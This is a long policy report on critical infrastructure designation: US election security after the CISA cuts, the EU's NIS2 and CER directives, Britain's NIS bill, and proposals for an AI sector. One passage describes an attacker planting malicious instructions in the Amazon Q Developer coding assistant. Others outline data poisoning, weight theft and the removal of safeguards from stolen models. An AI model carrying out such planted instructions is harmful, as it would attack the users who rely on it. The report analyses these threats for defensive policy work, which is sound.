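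The administration says CISA had exceeded its legal authority. A spokesman told Votebeat that under Biden the agency had engaged in "electioneering and censorship", meaning its work with social media companies and state officials against false claims about elections. Republicans had complained about that work for years. Their complaint might justify ending the work, and CISA did put much of its disinformation staff on leave. But it doesn't explain why the agency also stopped paying for network sensors and threat warnings, which are unrelated to online posts.

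On 23 June 2025 hackers broke into Arizona's online portal for candidates and replaced their photographs with an image of Ayatollah Khomeini. Security officials were moderately confident that the attackers were Iranian or linked to Iran. The state contained the breach with help from its National Guard and its own homeland security department, and the hackers did not reach voter records or vote-counting systems. The Arizona Secretary of State's *Day Late and a Dollar Short* (2026) presents this as a success achieved without meaningful help from CISA. His office wrote the report to ask for $32 million in federal money, so it had reason to stress the lack of federal help. According to the report, the state legislature had also not funded most of the office's requests for cybersecurity money since 2023, so the federal cuts were only part of Arizona's problem.

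Election officials also began to distrust DHS, for a reason similar to the secretaries' concerns in 2017. *Election Officials Fear Trump Has Compromised Cybersecurity Agency* (Mannix, 2026) reports that, a few months into Trump's second term, political appointees at the department asked CISA to secretly acquire a voting machine, hack it, and report any flaws to them so that they could inform the White House. The appointees did not want CISA to tell the manufacturer, as it normally would. Staff repeatedly said they could not do it, partly because the people with the necessary skills had just lost their jobs, and the appointees gave up. The account comes from two former officials, one of whom feared that the White House would use the flaws to reject election results it disliked. Three election technology companies told Votebeat that they had cut back on sharing sensitive information with CISA.

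The federal government also put pressure on the states in other ways. The Justice Department sued Arizona for its full voter registration database in January 2026 and lost in April. In March Trump ordered federal agencies to draw up lists of eligible voters and restrict postal ballots to the people on them, but a court blocked key parts of the order in June. In July Markwayne Mullin, who had succeeded Noem at DHS, told states to run their voter rolls through a departmental database or risk losing federal grants they had welcomed. The secretaries were right in 2017 to expect federal attempts to direct elections, but wrong to expect them to come through the designation. It gave DHS no power to compel anyone, and the administration did not rely on it.

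### Help for the 2026 midterms

Congress tried to restore the support in a statement accompanying the appropriations act of April 2026, which directed CISA to continue the elections ISAC and keep an election adviser in every region. Unlike the text of an act, such a statement doesn't bind an agency. By 2 September CISA had passed none of the more than $39.6 million involved to the ISAC, according to a letter from Senator Alex Padilla's office (2026). Padilla, who signed the letter with Representative Joseph Morelle, was California's secretary of state in 2017, when he said that the designation raised "important questions".

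The ISAC survived by charging for membership. Governing reported that for the November 2025 elections, the ISAC could no longer share news between members in real time and instead sent out reports every two hours. The federal government was still giving it threat information. By the summer of 2026, it had members in 44 states. Some state governments paid for all their local offices to join, while in other states each county decided whether it could afford membership.

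CISA officials began to rebuild in July, when they told Congress that they were reassigning remaining staff as liaisons to the states. Sneed, Lyngaas and Perez report in *Trump admin tries to rebuild election security infrastructure it gutted* that a CISA official privately told congressional staff the agency had lost too many people to provide its normal help before the vote. On 24 September, 40 days before the election, CISA published a 13-page plan offering free vulnerability scans, training and information about threats. ABC News' *40 days to midterms, election officials say new US cyber plan comes too late* (2026) reports that several secretaries of state told the Associated Press that tabletop exercises and penetration tests, in which hired experts try to break into a system, had not been available in the run-up to the election. Minnesota expected to spend about $250,000 on private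 testing. Arizona moved $650,000 within its budget to pay for temporary monitoring.

CISA's support for election offices never stopped entirely. West Virginia's Republican secretary of state, Kris Warner, said that CISA had continued to check his public websites for free, and his office had hired one of the agency's departing election advisers. Officials in a few other states got security assessments by not mentioning in their requests that the systems were for elections. The designation had become a disadvantage for those offices, because CISA would still help a state government with an ordinary computer system but might refuse to help with an election system.

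Opinions about the damage only partly followed party lines. NOTUS's *States Are Struggling to Replace the Election Cybersecurity Infrastructure Trump Dismantled* reports that Missouri's Republican secretary of state, Denny Hoskins, was unconcerned. Iowa's Paul Pate, also a Republican, said his office had learned from CISA how to run its own exercises and teach them to others, but complained that cybersecurity costs had "gone crazy". About two dozen states ban private funding for elections, and some of those bans prevent election offices from accepting free help from companies and charities.

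*Federal drawdown of election support 'destroyed' ongoing relationships, experts say* (Nextgov, 2026) reports on a survey that the Brennan Center, a voting rights institute, described to Congress in April. In it, 75 per cent of state and local election officials said their governments had not provided enough money to replace the lost federal support, though these officials had an interest in asking for more. States could not buy a national picture of foreign threats drawn from several intelligence agencies. Geoff Hale, who used to work on elections at CISA, put the resulting gap in information at 14 to 18 months.

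CISA had run a war room for every federal election since 2018 to trade information with state and local officials as problems arose. On the eve of the 2026 vote, the New York Times reported that the agency would be largely absent, according to Political Wire's *CISA Retreats From Election Security Ahead of Midterms* (2026).

### Whether the designation still stands

The 2017 designation of election systems as critical infrastructure is still in force. No DHS secretary has rescinded it, and DHS referred to it when announcing its September plan (Newsroom America, *DHS Releases 2026 Election Infrastructure Security Plan*, 2026). The subsector's clearance programme also still exists, but in March 2026 NASS complained that CISA was not processing new applications, which left newly elected secretaries of state unable to see secret intelligence.

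The White House's 2027 budget proposal would end CISA's election security programme and permanently remove the dedicated advisers. Paul Lux, a Florida election supervisor who chairs the elections ISAC, suggested in January 2026 that a more independent body such as the Election Assistance Commission might do the work better. Trump has since forced out the commission's three remaining members, according to the New York Times article *Trump Has Systematically Dismantled Election Security Efforts*. Ryan Macias, a former CISA contractor, thinks that if CISA offers its services again, states may accept a scan or a building inspection but keep their most sensitive weaknesses to themselves. He says that is closer to how other sectors already deal with the agency.

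## How the European Union writes sectors into law

Being on the American list did not protect election offices from the cuts of 2025. The European Union's list is part of its legislation and carries legal duties. To add or remove a sector, the European Commission, the EU's executive, must propose the change, and the European Parliament and the Council, where national governments vote, must both agree. The main law is a directive, which binds member states to a result but leaves them to write the national laws that achieve it, so a company in Antwerp answers to a Belgian law and a Belgian regulator.

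### From hand-picked operators to a rule about size

The first such law was the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2016/1148* (2016), known as the NIS (network and information systems) directive. It covered seven sectors: energy, transport, banking, financial market infrastructure, health, drinking water and digital infrastructure. Each member state had until 9 November 2018 to identify the "operators of essential services" on its territory. An organisation qualified if it provided a service that society or the economy could not do without, the service depended on computer networks, and an incident would seriously disrupt it. Cloud providers, online marketplaces and search engines formed a separate group with lighter supervision.

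Officials applied a test of consequences to one organisation at a time, much as American states did when they nominated assets to DHS, and reached very different results. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2019) compared how many operators each country had named per 100,000 inhabitants and listed the sectors that some governments had added on their own initiative.

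EU legislators said they wanted more uniformity because a company working in several countries faced several sets of rules, some of which conflicted, and because weak rules in one country could expose its neighbours. The EU had adopted the 2016 directive under its power to regulate the internal market, which helps explain why legislators cared about equal treatment as well as security.

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2022/2555* (2022), or NIS2, took away most of governments' choice over which organisations to cover. It normally applies to any organisation that is at least medium-sized and carries out an activity listed in either of its two annexes. Under the EU's standard 2003 definition, an organisation is at least medium-sized if it has 50 or more staff, or if its annual turnover and balance sheet both exceed €10 million. Staff at linked companies usually count towards the total,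 though a state may disregard them if the organisation runs its computer systems independently. Member states had until 17 April 2025 to list the organisations that qualify, and must review their lists at least every two years.

This rule is easy to apply, and it spares officials the engineering analysis that some American states said they could not do. But a firm's staff numbers are a poor guide to how much harm a cyberattack on it would cause. A biscuit maker with 60 employees qualifies, while a firm of 20 that maintains the control software for several dams may not.

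NIS2 applies regardless of size to telecoms providers, companies that run the internet's address system, and trust service providers, which vouch for digital signatures and certificates. It also covers a small organisation in a listed sector if the organisation is the country's only provider of an essential service, if its failure could significantly affect public safety, security or health, if it could set off wider disruption, or if it has particular national or regional importance. Governments still have to decide case by case which small organisations meet these criteria.

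### The 18 sectors

Annex I lists 11 "sectors of high criticality" and Annex II lists seven "other critical sectors". Ten of the 18 were new.

| Sector | Annex | Position under the 2016 directive |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | I | Included; NIS2 adds hydrogen and district heating and cooling |
| Transport | I | Included |
| Banking | I | Included |
| Financial market infrastructure | I | Included |
| Health | I | Included; NIS2 adds medicine makers and some laboratories |
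| Drinking water | I | Included |
| Waste water | I | New |
| Digital infrastructure | I | Partly included; NIS2 adds data centres and telecoms networks |
| Managed IT services for businesses | I | New |
| Public administration | I | New |
| Space | I | New |
| Postal and courier services | II | New |
| Waste management | II | New |
| Chemicals | II | New |
| Food | II | New |
| Manufacturing | II | New |
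| Digital providers | II | Partly included; NIS2 adds social networks |
| Research | II | New |

The EU added space to Annex I of NIS2 in December 2022, about 16 months before Biden left it off the American list. The entry covers only operators of ground-based infrastructure that supports services from space, such as control stations, and does not mention satellites. The EU also avoided the dispute over a lead agency that held up the American proposal, because NIS2 lets each member state choose which authorities supervise which organisations.

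Managed service providers run computer systems for other businesses, often remotely, so an attacker who breaks into one may reach its customers too. The case for including them in NIS2 resembles the American case for including critical manufacturing. The manufacturing entry in NIS2 is more specific than the American one, naming medical devices, computers and electronics, electrical equipment, machinery, vehicles and other transport equipment.

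Neither annex names AI developers. An AI developer falls under NIS2 only if part of its business matches a listed activity. The most likely match is cloud computing, which the directive defines as on-demand access to a "scalable and elastic pool of shareable computing resources". A company that rents out computing power plainly meets that definition, but one that sells access to a model running on someone else's servers has more room to argue that it does not. Data centres that serve customers are easier to classify. The recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the start of the directive, exclude data centres that a company runs purely for its own use.

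### Parliaments, town halls and schools

Central government departments fall under NIS2 whatever their size, but the definition of public administration leaves out courts, parliaments and central banks. The Commission's 2020 proposal did not contain this exclusion. The Parliament and the Council added it during negotiations, and the Council of the European Union (2022) circulated the resulting text with the changes to the proposal marked. The reason is probably constitutional, since a supervisor under NIS2 is usually part of the government, and it would be awkward for a government office to inspect the parliament that scrutinises it or the judges who rule on its decisions. Central banks have their own guarantees of independence.

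Public bodies that work mainly in national security, defence or law enforcement are also excluded, because member states keep responsibility for national security. Public bodies whose work is only marginally related to these areas are still covered.

The Commission wanted NIS2 to cover regional governments as defined by the EU's statistical map of regions. The final text lets each state decide what counts as a region, and covers a regional body only if a risk assessment finds that disrupting its services could significantly affect critical activities. Member states also decide whether to cover local government. Cost is probably part of the reason, since the EU has tens of thousands of municipalities and many are too small to employ security staff. In a country that leaves local government out, a town hall that keeps the electoral register has no duties under NIS2, even though losing the register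 could disrupt a national vote.

Governments may also choose whether to cover educational institutions, "in particular" those that carry out critical research. The research sector in Annex II covers organisations that do applied research for commercial purposes but expressly excludes educational institutions, so a private laboratory may be covered when a university laboratory doing similar work is not. Schools have been on the American list of critical infrastructure since 2006 and have received little from it. European schools are usually not covered, and a government that adds them must also supervise them.

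### What the organisations must do

NIS2 divides the organisations it covers into essential and important entities. Essential entities are mainly organisations in the Annex I sectors with at least 250 staff, or with a turnover above €50 million and a balance sheet above €43 million. Central government, the main providers of internet addresses and certain others are essential regardless of size. Nearly all other organisations it covers are important entities. Both classes have the same security duties but differ in how closely the authorities supervise them and how much they can be fined.

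Article 21 requires "appropriate and proportionate" measures covering ten areas. Organisations must analyse their risks, check whether their defences work, and plan for handling incidents, restoring backups and managing a crisis. They must also address the security of their direct suppliers and of the systems they buy or build, including how they deal with newly found flaws. The remaining areas are staff training and basic good practice, encryption, access control and, where appropriate, multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password.

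How much an organisation must do in each area depends on its size, the cost, its exposure, and the likelihood and severity of incidents, so a food company need not do as much as a national grid operator. Because likelihood is a factor, AI-enabled attacks can raise the legal standard without any amendment. If attacks on mid-sized manufacturers become more likely, measures that were proportionate in 2022 may no longer be enough. The American statutory definition, by contrast, does not include likelihood. The EU's flexible standard leaves companies unsure in advance what a regulator will accept, though the Commission has written more detailed rules for cloud providers, data centres and some other digital businesses.

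Under Article 20, an organisation's management body must approve its security measures, oversee them and take training. Member states must make it possible to hold members of that body liable if the organisation breaches Article 21, although national rules on the liability of public officials still apply.

Organisations must report an incident if it causes, or could cause, severe disruption or financial loss, or considerable damage to other people. Within 24 hours of discovering the incident, they must send an early warning to the national incident response team or regulator, stating whether they suspect a malicious act and whether other countries might be affected. Within 72 hours of discovery, they must send an initial assessment of the incident's severity. A final report on the cause and the remedies is due within a month of that assessment. Where appropriate, they must also tell their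 customers.

The authorities should reply within 24 hours of the early warning where possible, and must give advice if the company asks for it. Reporting does not by itself increase the company's liability. This offers some of the reassurance that American companies lost when Noem abolished CIPAC, but the report may still reveal that the company had neglected its duties.

Regulators can inspect an essential entity without any sign that it is breaking the rules. They can make random checks and order regular security audits, which the entity normally pays for. With an important entity, they act only after receiving evidence or an indication of a breach. Regulators can give either class binding orders to fix problems. If an essential entity ignores such an order, they can have its licence suspended or seek to have its chief executive temporarily banned from management, though neither measure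 applies to public bodies.

For breaches of Articles 21 and 23, each state must set a maximum fine for essential entities of at least €10 million or 2 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For important entities, the maximum must be at least €7 million or 1.4 per cent, whichever is higher. In both classes, the percentage exceeds the fixed sum only when turnover passes €500 million, so the fixed sum is the ceiling for most companies. Each state decides whether its public bodies can be fined.

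### A food manufacturer and a waterworks

A company that makes frozen meals and employs 60 people is an important entity under NIS2, because industrial food production is in Annex II and 60 staff make the company medium-sized. With 600 staff it would still be an important entity, because size alone does not make an Annex II company essential. It must meet the security and reporting duties, but can expect an inspection only after something suggests it has broken the rules. If its annual turnover is €15 million, its maximum fine is at least €7 million, nearly half its annual sales, because 1.4 per cent of turnover is only €210,000 and the higher figure applies. A regulator could hardly impose that for an ordinary lapse, since fines must be proportionate.

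A waterworks that employs 30 people is in a more critical sector, because drinking water is in Annex I, but it normally falls outside NIS2 because it is small. Pipes and treatment plants are expensive, so its balance sheet may exceed €10 million. If its turnover does too, it counts as medium-sized and is covered despite its small staff. Ownership by a town does not by itself bring it under the directive. The EU's usual definition denies small-company status to most firms in which public bodies hold at least a quarter of the shares or votes, but NIS2 does not apply that rule.

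The more likely route is an exception. The exception for sole providers covers the only provider in a member state, so being the only supplier in a town is a weak argument by itself. The government has a better case if contaminated or interrupted water could significantly affect public health, or if a regional hospital depends on the supply. The waterworks has the same duties under NIS2 as a larger supplier if the government identifies it on one of these grounds, and none otherwise.

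AI reduces the effort needed to attack small suppliers, among other organisations, so this gap matters more now than when legislators set the directive's scope. NIS2's weaker remedy is to require each national cybersecurity strategy to include guidance and assistance for small and medium-sized businesses, especially those outside the directive's scope. This is similar to the voluntary help that American waterworks can request from CISA.

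The rules affect some small firms indirectly, because their larger customers must consider the security of direct suppliers and usually do so by putting requirements into contracts.

### Naming critical entities one by one

The EU kept the older method for physical threats. On the same day as NIS2, it adopted *Directive (EU) 2022/2557* (2022), the Critical Entities Resilience Directive, which replaced a 2008 directive limited to energy and transport. The new directive covers natural disasters, sabotage, terrorism and similar dangers, while NIS2 covers cybersecurity. Its 11 sectors are those in Annex I of NIS2, with food added and managed IT services removed.

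Under the Critical Entities Resilience Directive, each government names critical entities one by one after a national risk assessment. An entity qualifies if it provides an essential service, operates in the country with infrastructure there, and would cause significant disruption if an incident stopped it. States had until 17 July 2026 to make their first identifications. A named entity must assess its own risks and take measures such as protecting its sites and planning for recovery. Its duties begin ten months after the government notifies it, so an entity named at the deadline would have to comply by about mid-2027. Digital infrastructure is exempt from the main duties because NIS2 already requires operators to protect the physical surroundings of their systems.

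Any organisation that a government identifies under this directive also becomes an essential entity under NIS2, whatever its size. The 30-person waterworks, if identified, would go from having no cybersecurity duties to facing the closest supervision that NIS2 provides.

The EU uses a size rule in one directive and national governments' judgement in the other. The size rule suits cybersecurity, where thousands of organisations need similar basic precautions. Guarding sites and arranging alternative supplies cost more and depend on the particular site, so it makes sense for governments to pick fewer organisations. However, two governments can judge similar companies differently, which is what made the 2016 directive so uneven.

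### Late national laws

Member states had until 17 October 2024 to write NIS2 into national law. On 28 November 2024 the Commission opened infringement proceedings against 23 of the 27 states for missing the deadline. On 7 May 2025 it sent 19 of them a reasoned opinion, the last formal warning before it can take a state to the EU's Court of Justice and ask for financial penalties.

Germany was one of the 19, and its law took effect in December 2025, more than 13 months late. According to heise online's *Cybersecurity*, the country had hardly completed the formalities when the Commission proposed changing the directive again.

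Delay matters more for a directive than for a law that applies directly. Until a state passes its own law, its regulators cannot fine a private company for failing to meet the new requirements, even if a competitor across the border already has to meet them. In its first years, NIS2 therefore reproduced some of the differences between states that it was meant to end. The late start also means there is little evidence of its effects.

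### The Commission's 2026 proposal

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Directive as regards simplification measures* (2026), published on 20 January, would amend NIS2 to simplify compliance and clarify who falls under which country's authority. The Parliament and the Council must agree to it before it can take effect. Inside Privacy's *European Commission proposes targeted amendments to NIS2 to simplify compliance* (2026) connects it to a November 2025 package in which the Commission proposed a single framework for reporting cyber incidents.

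The proposal's main change would be a new category of "small mid-caps", which Morrison Foerster's *Easing the NIS2 Burden* describes as companies with fewer than 750 employees and either a turnover of no more than €150 million or a balance sheet of no more than €129 million. In general, only organisations above that threshold would be "essential". An electricity distributor with 400 staff and a turnover of €120 million is "essential" today. It would become "important", which means it would keep its security and reporting duties but no longer face routine audits.

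The Commission expects the changes to ease compliance for 28,700 companies, including 6,200 micro and small ones, according to TechInformed's *EU Cybersecurity Act revamp aims to phase out high-risk suppliers*. The article's figure of 22,500 companies for the new category equals the remainder, so adding it to the total would count those companies twice.

Whether this weakens protection depends on how many audits regulators would otherwise have carried out. A regulator with few inspectors may do more good by concentrating on the largest operators. But inspections prompted by evidence of a breach often come after the attack, and an attack on a distributor with 400 staff can still leave a region without power.

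The proposal would also add to the list operators of submarine data cables and providers of the EU's planned digital identity and business wallets, according to Freshfields' *EU cybersecurity package*. A&O Shearman's *European Commission announces new cybersecurity package* reports that the proposal would cover dual-use infrastructure, which serves both civilian and military purposes, regardless of size. It would also clarify which electricity producers are covered by setting a threshold of one megawatt.

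The proposal would also make rules more uniform across states. States can now demand more than NIS2 requires, but they could no longer add to the detailed security requirements that the Commission sets in implementing acts, according to the European Parliament's *Amending the NIS 2 Directive as regards simplification measures*. The Commission would also issue guidelines to stop large companies from passing excessive obligations on to suppliers, and all states would collect data on ransomware attacks in the same way. A single standard would help companies that work in several countries, but it would give governments less freedom to impose stricter rules in response to AI-enabled attacks.

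NIS2 requires the Commission to review the directive by 17 October 2027 and every three years after that, including whether the sectors and size thresholds are still right. The Commission must report to the Parliament and the Council but, like DHS in its five-yearly review, it can conclude that the list should stay as it is.

### Britain's data centres

The United Kingdom took the two steps, designating a sector and imposing security duties on it, separately. On 12 September 2024 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, designated data centres as critical national infrastructure, the first addition to the British list since space and defence in 2015. The status gave the industry a dedicated team of officials to watch for threats, priority access to the National Cyber Security Centre, and help in coordinating the emergency services during an incident. It imposed no security duties, so at that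 point a British data centre was in roughly the same position as a company in a listed American sector.

Britain left the EU before NIS2 was adopted and still relies on its 2018 regulations, which are based on the 2016 directive. In a debate recorded in Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, a minister told Parliament that the regulations cover energy, health, transport, drinking water, digital infrastructure and some digital services. "We regulate only where we must", the minister said. The list omits food, waste water and public administration, which NIS2 covers.

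On 12 November 2025, the UK government introduced a bill to update the regulations, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill Explanatory Notes* (2025). Kennedys' *The bill reshaping the cyber security landscape (UK)* lists the additions as data centres, managed service providers, critical suppliers that the authorities designate, and large load controllers, which can remotely change how much electricity many devices use. The bill combines the EU's two methods by defining whole categories in law and letting officials name particular suppliers.

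The bill as introduced measured the size of data centres by electrical capacity instead of staff. It covered those of at least one megawatt, or ten megawatts if a company runs the site only for its own use. This suits an industry in which a few dozen people can run a very large site. It would also cover a large data centre that an AI company builds for itself, which NIS2 leaves out.

The UK bill's reporting rules follow NIS2 closely, with a first notice within 24 hours and a fuller report within 72. They cover significant incidents that have compromised a system but not yet disrupted a service. Data centres and IT providers would also have to identify the customers an incident has probably harmed and keep them informed, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). The maximum fine in the bill as introduced was £17 million or 4 per cent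 of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, a larger share of turnover than the EU's minimum. Peers debated whether executives should be personally liable, according to SC Media UK's *UK peers debate personal liability for executives in cybersecurity bill*. The EU settled that question in Article 20 of NIS2.

On 19 October 2026 the government tabled a late amendment to the bill to help it learn how cybersecurity incidents involving AI occur and prevent them from recurring, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Ministers would set the details later, after consulting industry, through secondary legislation (rules made under powers in an act).

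The bill has moved slowly. UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, the official record of its versions, shows that the government reintroduced it in the Commons in a new session in May 2026 and that it reached the Lords in June. The Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, and the Lords were due to consider the bill again on 7 December, so it was not yet law at the start of December.

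Even after the bill passes, most duties will need secondary legislation before they apply. Compliance Hub (2026), a website on security regulation, expects them to take effect around 2028. By then, British data centres would have been critical infrastructure for more than three years without the duties the government says they need.

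## The case for adding sectors

On 29 April 2026 a House Homeland Security subcommittee held a hearing on data centres, telecoms networks and satellites. One member, Vince Fong, asked whether Congress should follow Britain, which treats each of the three as a separate critical infrastructure sector. All the witnesses said it should, according to MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology.

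Proposals to lengthen the list differ in what they would add. The broadest, *The Invisible Backbone* (August 2026) from the non-profit Americans for Responsible Innovation, calls for a sector covering the AI industry from chip design to the services that customers use. *Securing the Stack* (2026), from the American Security Project, a Washington research group, proposes a narrower sector covering AI data centres. Montgomery (2026), a retired rear admiral at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, asked the subcommittee for a space sector led by NASA. For data centres, he asked only that Congress make CISA explain where they fit among the existing sectors, a smaller request than some coverage of the hearing suggested.

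### What an AI sector would contain

Americans for Responsible Innovation defines the AI sector as the organisations, facilities and technologies that exist primarily to develop, train, deploy or operate AI. The sector would include developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, their models, and the models' weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves. It would also include the data centres that run AI, the companies that design and make specialised chips, and the platforms that deliver models to customers. Power lines and water mains would stay in their own sectors, but a generator on a data centre's campus would be part of the AI sector.

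The American Security Project would include only the largest data centres. It takes its threshold from Trump's July 2025 executive order on data centre permits, which covers sites that add more than 100 megawatts of electricity demand for AI work. The threshold in Britain's bill is one megawatt.

Both proposed sectors could exclude general-purpose data centres. Amazon, Microsoft and Google sell computing power for AI and for everything else, and a data centre that hosts banks, airlines and shopping sites does not exist primarily for AI. Yet the advocates' best evidence of the harm a failure would cause comes from data centres like these.

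### How AI does on the official tests

Americans for Responsible Innovation measures AI against the four tests that DHS proposed in 2021. It argues that the parts of the industry form a coherent sector because they all help to produce or deliver AI computing. That gives them a stronger claim to a common function than shops and hotels, which are already a sector. The chip industry fits least well because many of the most advanced factories are in East Asia, where an American designation can help officials prepare for a shortage but cannot help protect the factories.

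To show the gap in governance, the group contrasts AI with space and the bioeconomy, the two candidates that Biden passed over. The Federal Communications Commission and the military already oversaw much of the space industry, and officials thought the risks to the bioeconomy were not distinctive enough. The group argues that no agency has comparable authority over AI and that AI companies face unusual dangers. Attackers can tamper with a model's training data, steal its weights, or copy its abilities through distillation, which means sending it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers.

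The contrast between AI and space is weaker than it looks. Biden's officials said they had left space out because it was part of so many other sectors, and the group's main argument is that AI is part of every sector. Advocates of an AI sector would do better to reject the officials' reasoning, as Montgomery does for space. He argues that overlap between sectors is "precisely why it is necessary" to have one agency in charge.

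The remaining administrative test is whether the companies need a partnership they do not already have. AI developers have strong commercial reasons to protect their own models and their users' data, but each company protects only its own systems and cannot easily see an attack on a competitor or a shared supplier. This is a sound argument for some kind of standing forum, though not necessarily for a new sector.

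### One failure and many customers

The test of consequences matters most because it comes from the statute, and advocates rely on market concentration to argue that it is met. Montgomery, describing the data centre industry, told the subcommittee that Amazon, Microsoft and Google have 63 per cent of the market. His source ranks cloud providers worldwide, so the figure is better read as a share of global cloud computing than of American data centres.

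He also described an October 2025 outage, in which a fault in the system that translates internet names into addresses disrupted one region of Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business. The payment app Venmo, the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, Delta Air Lines, AT&T and several global banks had trouble. The outage lasted less than a day and may have cost the world economy billions of dollars. A configuration error caused it, and Montgomery argued that deliberate sabotage would have lasted longer and done more damage.

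That is probably right, but the statute asks for a "debilitating" impact, and a day without Venmo falls far short of that. The outage shows how widely a failure at one provider can spread. The harm from a failure lasting a week or a month can only be inferred, though the number of banks and transport companies affected makes the inference reasonable.

Americans for Responsible Innovation extends the argument from data centres to the models themselves. Many organisations build on the same few models, so a flaw in one model can cause failures in many places at once. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal standards body, calls this condition "algorithmic monoculture". The group's best example is from July 2025, when an attacker inserted malicious instructions into the official version of Amazon Q Developer, a coding assistant with 964,000 installations. The attacker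 needed to get past only one company to reach all of its customers, and failed only because the instructions contained a syntax error.

The evidence that the country could not cope without the models is weaker. The group cites a 2024 survey in which 64 per cent of federal employees said they used AI at least several times a week, but frequent use does not prove dependence, since an official who loses a drafting tool can still write the letter. The American Security Project counted more than 440 government uses of AI classed as "high-impact", meaning that the system's output is the main basis for decisions with significant effects on citizens or national security. Agencies would find these harder to do without. Even so, an agency can often switch to a competitor's model faster than it can move all its records to another cloud, so the case for adding data centres is stronger than the case for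 adding models.

### The strikes on Amazon's data centres

Advocates can now point to an actual attack on data centres. On 1 March 2026 Iran's Revolutionary Guards struck three AWS sites in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain with drones, in what the American Security Project calls the first publicly confirmed military attack on data centres capable of running AI. Some accounts count only two sites. CyberScoop reported that the drones targeted two Amazon data centres and that a third, in Bahrain, was also struck.

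One of the attacks barely disrupted services. Another left millions of people in Dubai and Abu Dhabi unable to use transport, food delivery and financial services, according to Montgomery. Iran said it wanted to identify the centres' role in supporting enemy military and intelligence work. It was therefore targeting the American military's possible use of the cloud, and civilians lost services that ran in the same buildings.

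Other cases also support adding sectors. In 2024 hackers linked to Ukraine's security service claimed to have virtually destroyed a data centre used by Russian military, energy and telecoms organisations. Ukrainian drones have since hit the Russian online retailer Wildberries, disrupting internet services. The American Security Project reports that opponents of AI have attacked generators and other outdoor equipment at US data centres with homemade explosives.

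US designation would not have stopped the drones in the Gulf. It gives companies information and a point of contact but no air defences, and the American Security Project itself notes that no legal framework sets out what the US government owes to privately owned American data centres abroad. The strikes are more useful as a guide to what an enemy might attack in the United States. Montgomery expects Russia and China to favour cyberattacks over missiles there, and shared intelligence could be a real help in defending against cyberattacks.

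### AI as a target and AI as a weapon

The outage and the strikes support the claim that AI systems and the data centres they run on are valuable targets, and that the effects of losing them would spread. A separate claim, often made alongside this one, is that AI makes other targets easier to attack. Neither event supports it, since an Amazon configuration error caused the outage and Iran used drones in the strikes.

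Americans for Responsible Innovation opens with the second claim. Its first example is Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that found thousands of serious software flaws. The group warns that attackers could exploit such flaws while hospitals and utilities rush to fix them. This is a good reason to help hospitals and utilities, which have been on the list for years, but adding Anthropic to the list would not update the software at a waterworks.

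Someone who stole the weights of a model that is very good at finding software flaws could run it without the developer's safeguards and use it to attack any sector. Protecting a handful of AI companies from such theft would therefore help protect other sectors, which is the best argument for designating AI developers as well as data centres as critical infrastructure.

Model theft fits poorly with the 2001 statutory definition of critical infrastructure, which concerns the "incapacity or destruction" of a system, because a stolen model still works for its owner. The same is true of distillation. Data poisoning fits better, since a model that nobody can trust is arguably incapacitated. Officials could stretch the definition to cover theft, or Congress could require AI companies to protect their model weights without first finding that the loss of a model would cripple the country.

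### What advocates expect from a place on the list

Supporters mainly want a single agency in charge. Andy Ogles, the Tennessee Republican who chaired the April hearing, said it is unclear under current arrangements who should understand the risk to data centres, work with the industry or lead the response to an attack, according to ClearanceJobs. The American Security Project gives water as an example. A large data centre can draw up to 5 million gallons a day for cooling, often from a small municipal utility with few IT staff. The Environmental Protection Agency is responsible for the utility and CISA for information technology, but no federal body is responsible for the connection between them.

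Data centres and the electricity grid are each vulnerable to an attack on the other. An attacker who cut a data centre's power could take AI services offline. An attacker who controlled the data centre's workload could destabilise the grid by suddenly raising or lowering demand by more than 100 megawatts. Data centres have already disconnected unexpectedly from two of the main American grids, without any attack.

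Another argument for designation is access to government intelligence. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants the intelligence agencies to assess threats to AI and share their findings with the industry. CyberScoop reported that designation also gives access to free services, including incident response and security software. AI companies and cloud providers can afford most of those services, but they cannot buy secret intelligence. State election officials found that they could not buy it either when federal support declined.

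A new sector would also have its own coordinating council. Robert Mayer of USTelecom, the broadband industry's trade association, told the April hearing that data centre operators would benefit from "a unique coordinating council". ClearanceJobs quoted Doc McConnell of the security company Finite State, who saw value in pooling resources and identifying risks together but doubted that designation alone would achieve this.

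Advocates also expect better reporting of attacks. In the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022, Congress told CISA to write rules requiring organisations in the critical sectors to report serious incidents. The rules were still forthcoming in June 2026, when the American Security Project complained that operators rarely report intrusions into data centres because nothing obliges them to. But many data centre operators already belong to the information technology or communications sector, so the rules could cover them without a new sector. A data centre sector would add a chance to tailor the rules to individual sites.

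Neither group thinks designation is enough. In NSM-22, Biden only told agencies to review the powers they had, though the American Security Project describes it as giving each lead agency authority to set minimum security requirements. The group also asks CISA to publish minimum standards for AI data centres. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to have CISA audit the sites and work with companies on enforceable standards. Most of the security the two groups hope to gain would come from these measures, which Congress could enact without adding to the existing 16 sectors.

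Americans for Responsible Innovation also proposes that the lead agency help arrange finance and faster permits for new AI infrastructure, and coordinate use of the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct industry to meet national security needs. These roles would give the AI industry a commercial reason to welcome designation. But the same agency would then be both promoting data centres and warning about their weaknesses, a combination that regulators of other industries have found hard to manage.

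### The overlap with information technology

Critics' most obvious objection is that existing sectors already cover AI companies and data centres. Scott Algeier, who runs the information technology ISAC, told the April hearing that its members include data centre providers and that they are "already into the critical infrastructure discussions". Matt Hayden, the former DHS official who described the failed attempts to create a space sector, expects at least the most advanced models to count as critical infrastructure one day, but thinks they could be included in the information technology or communications sector.

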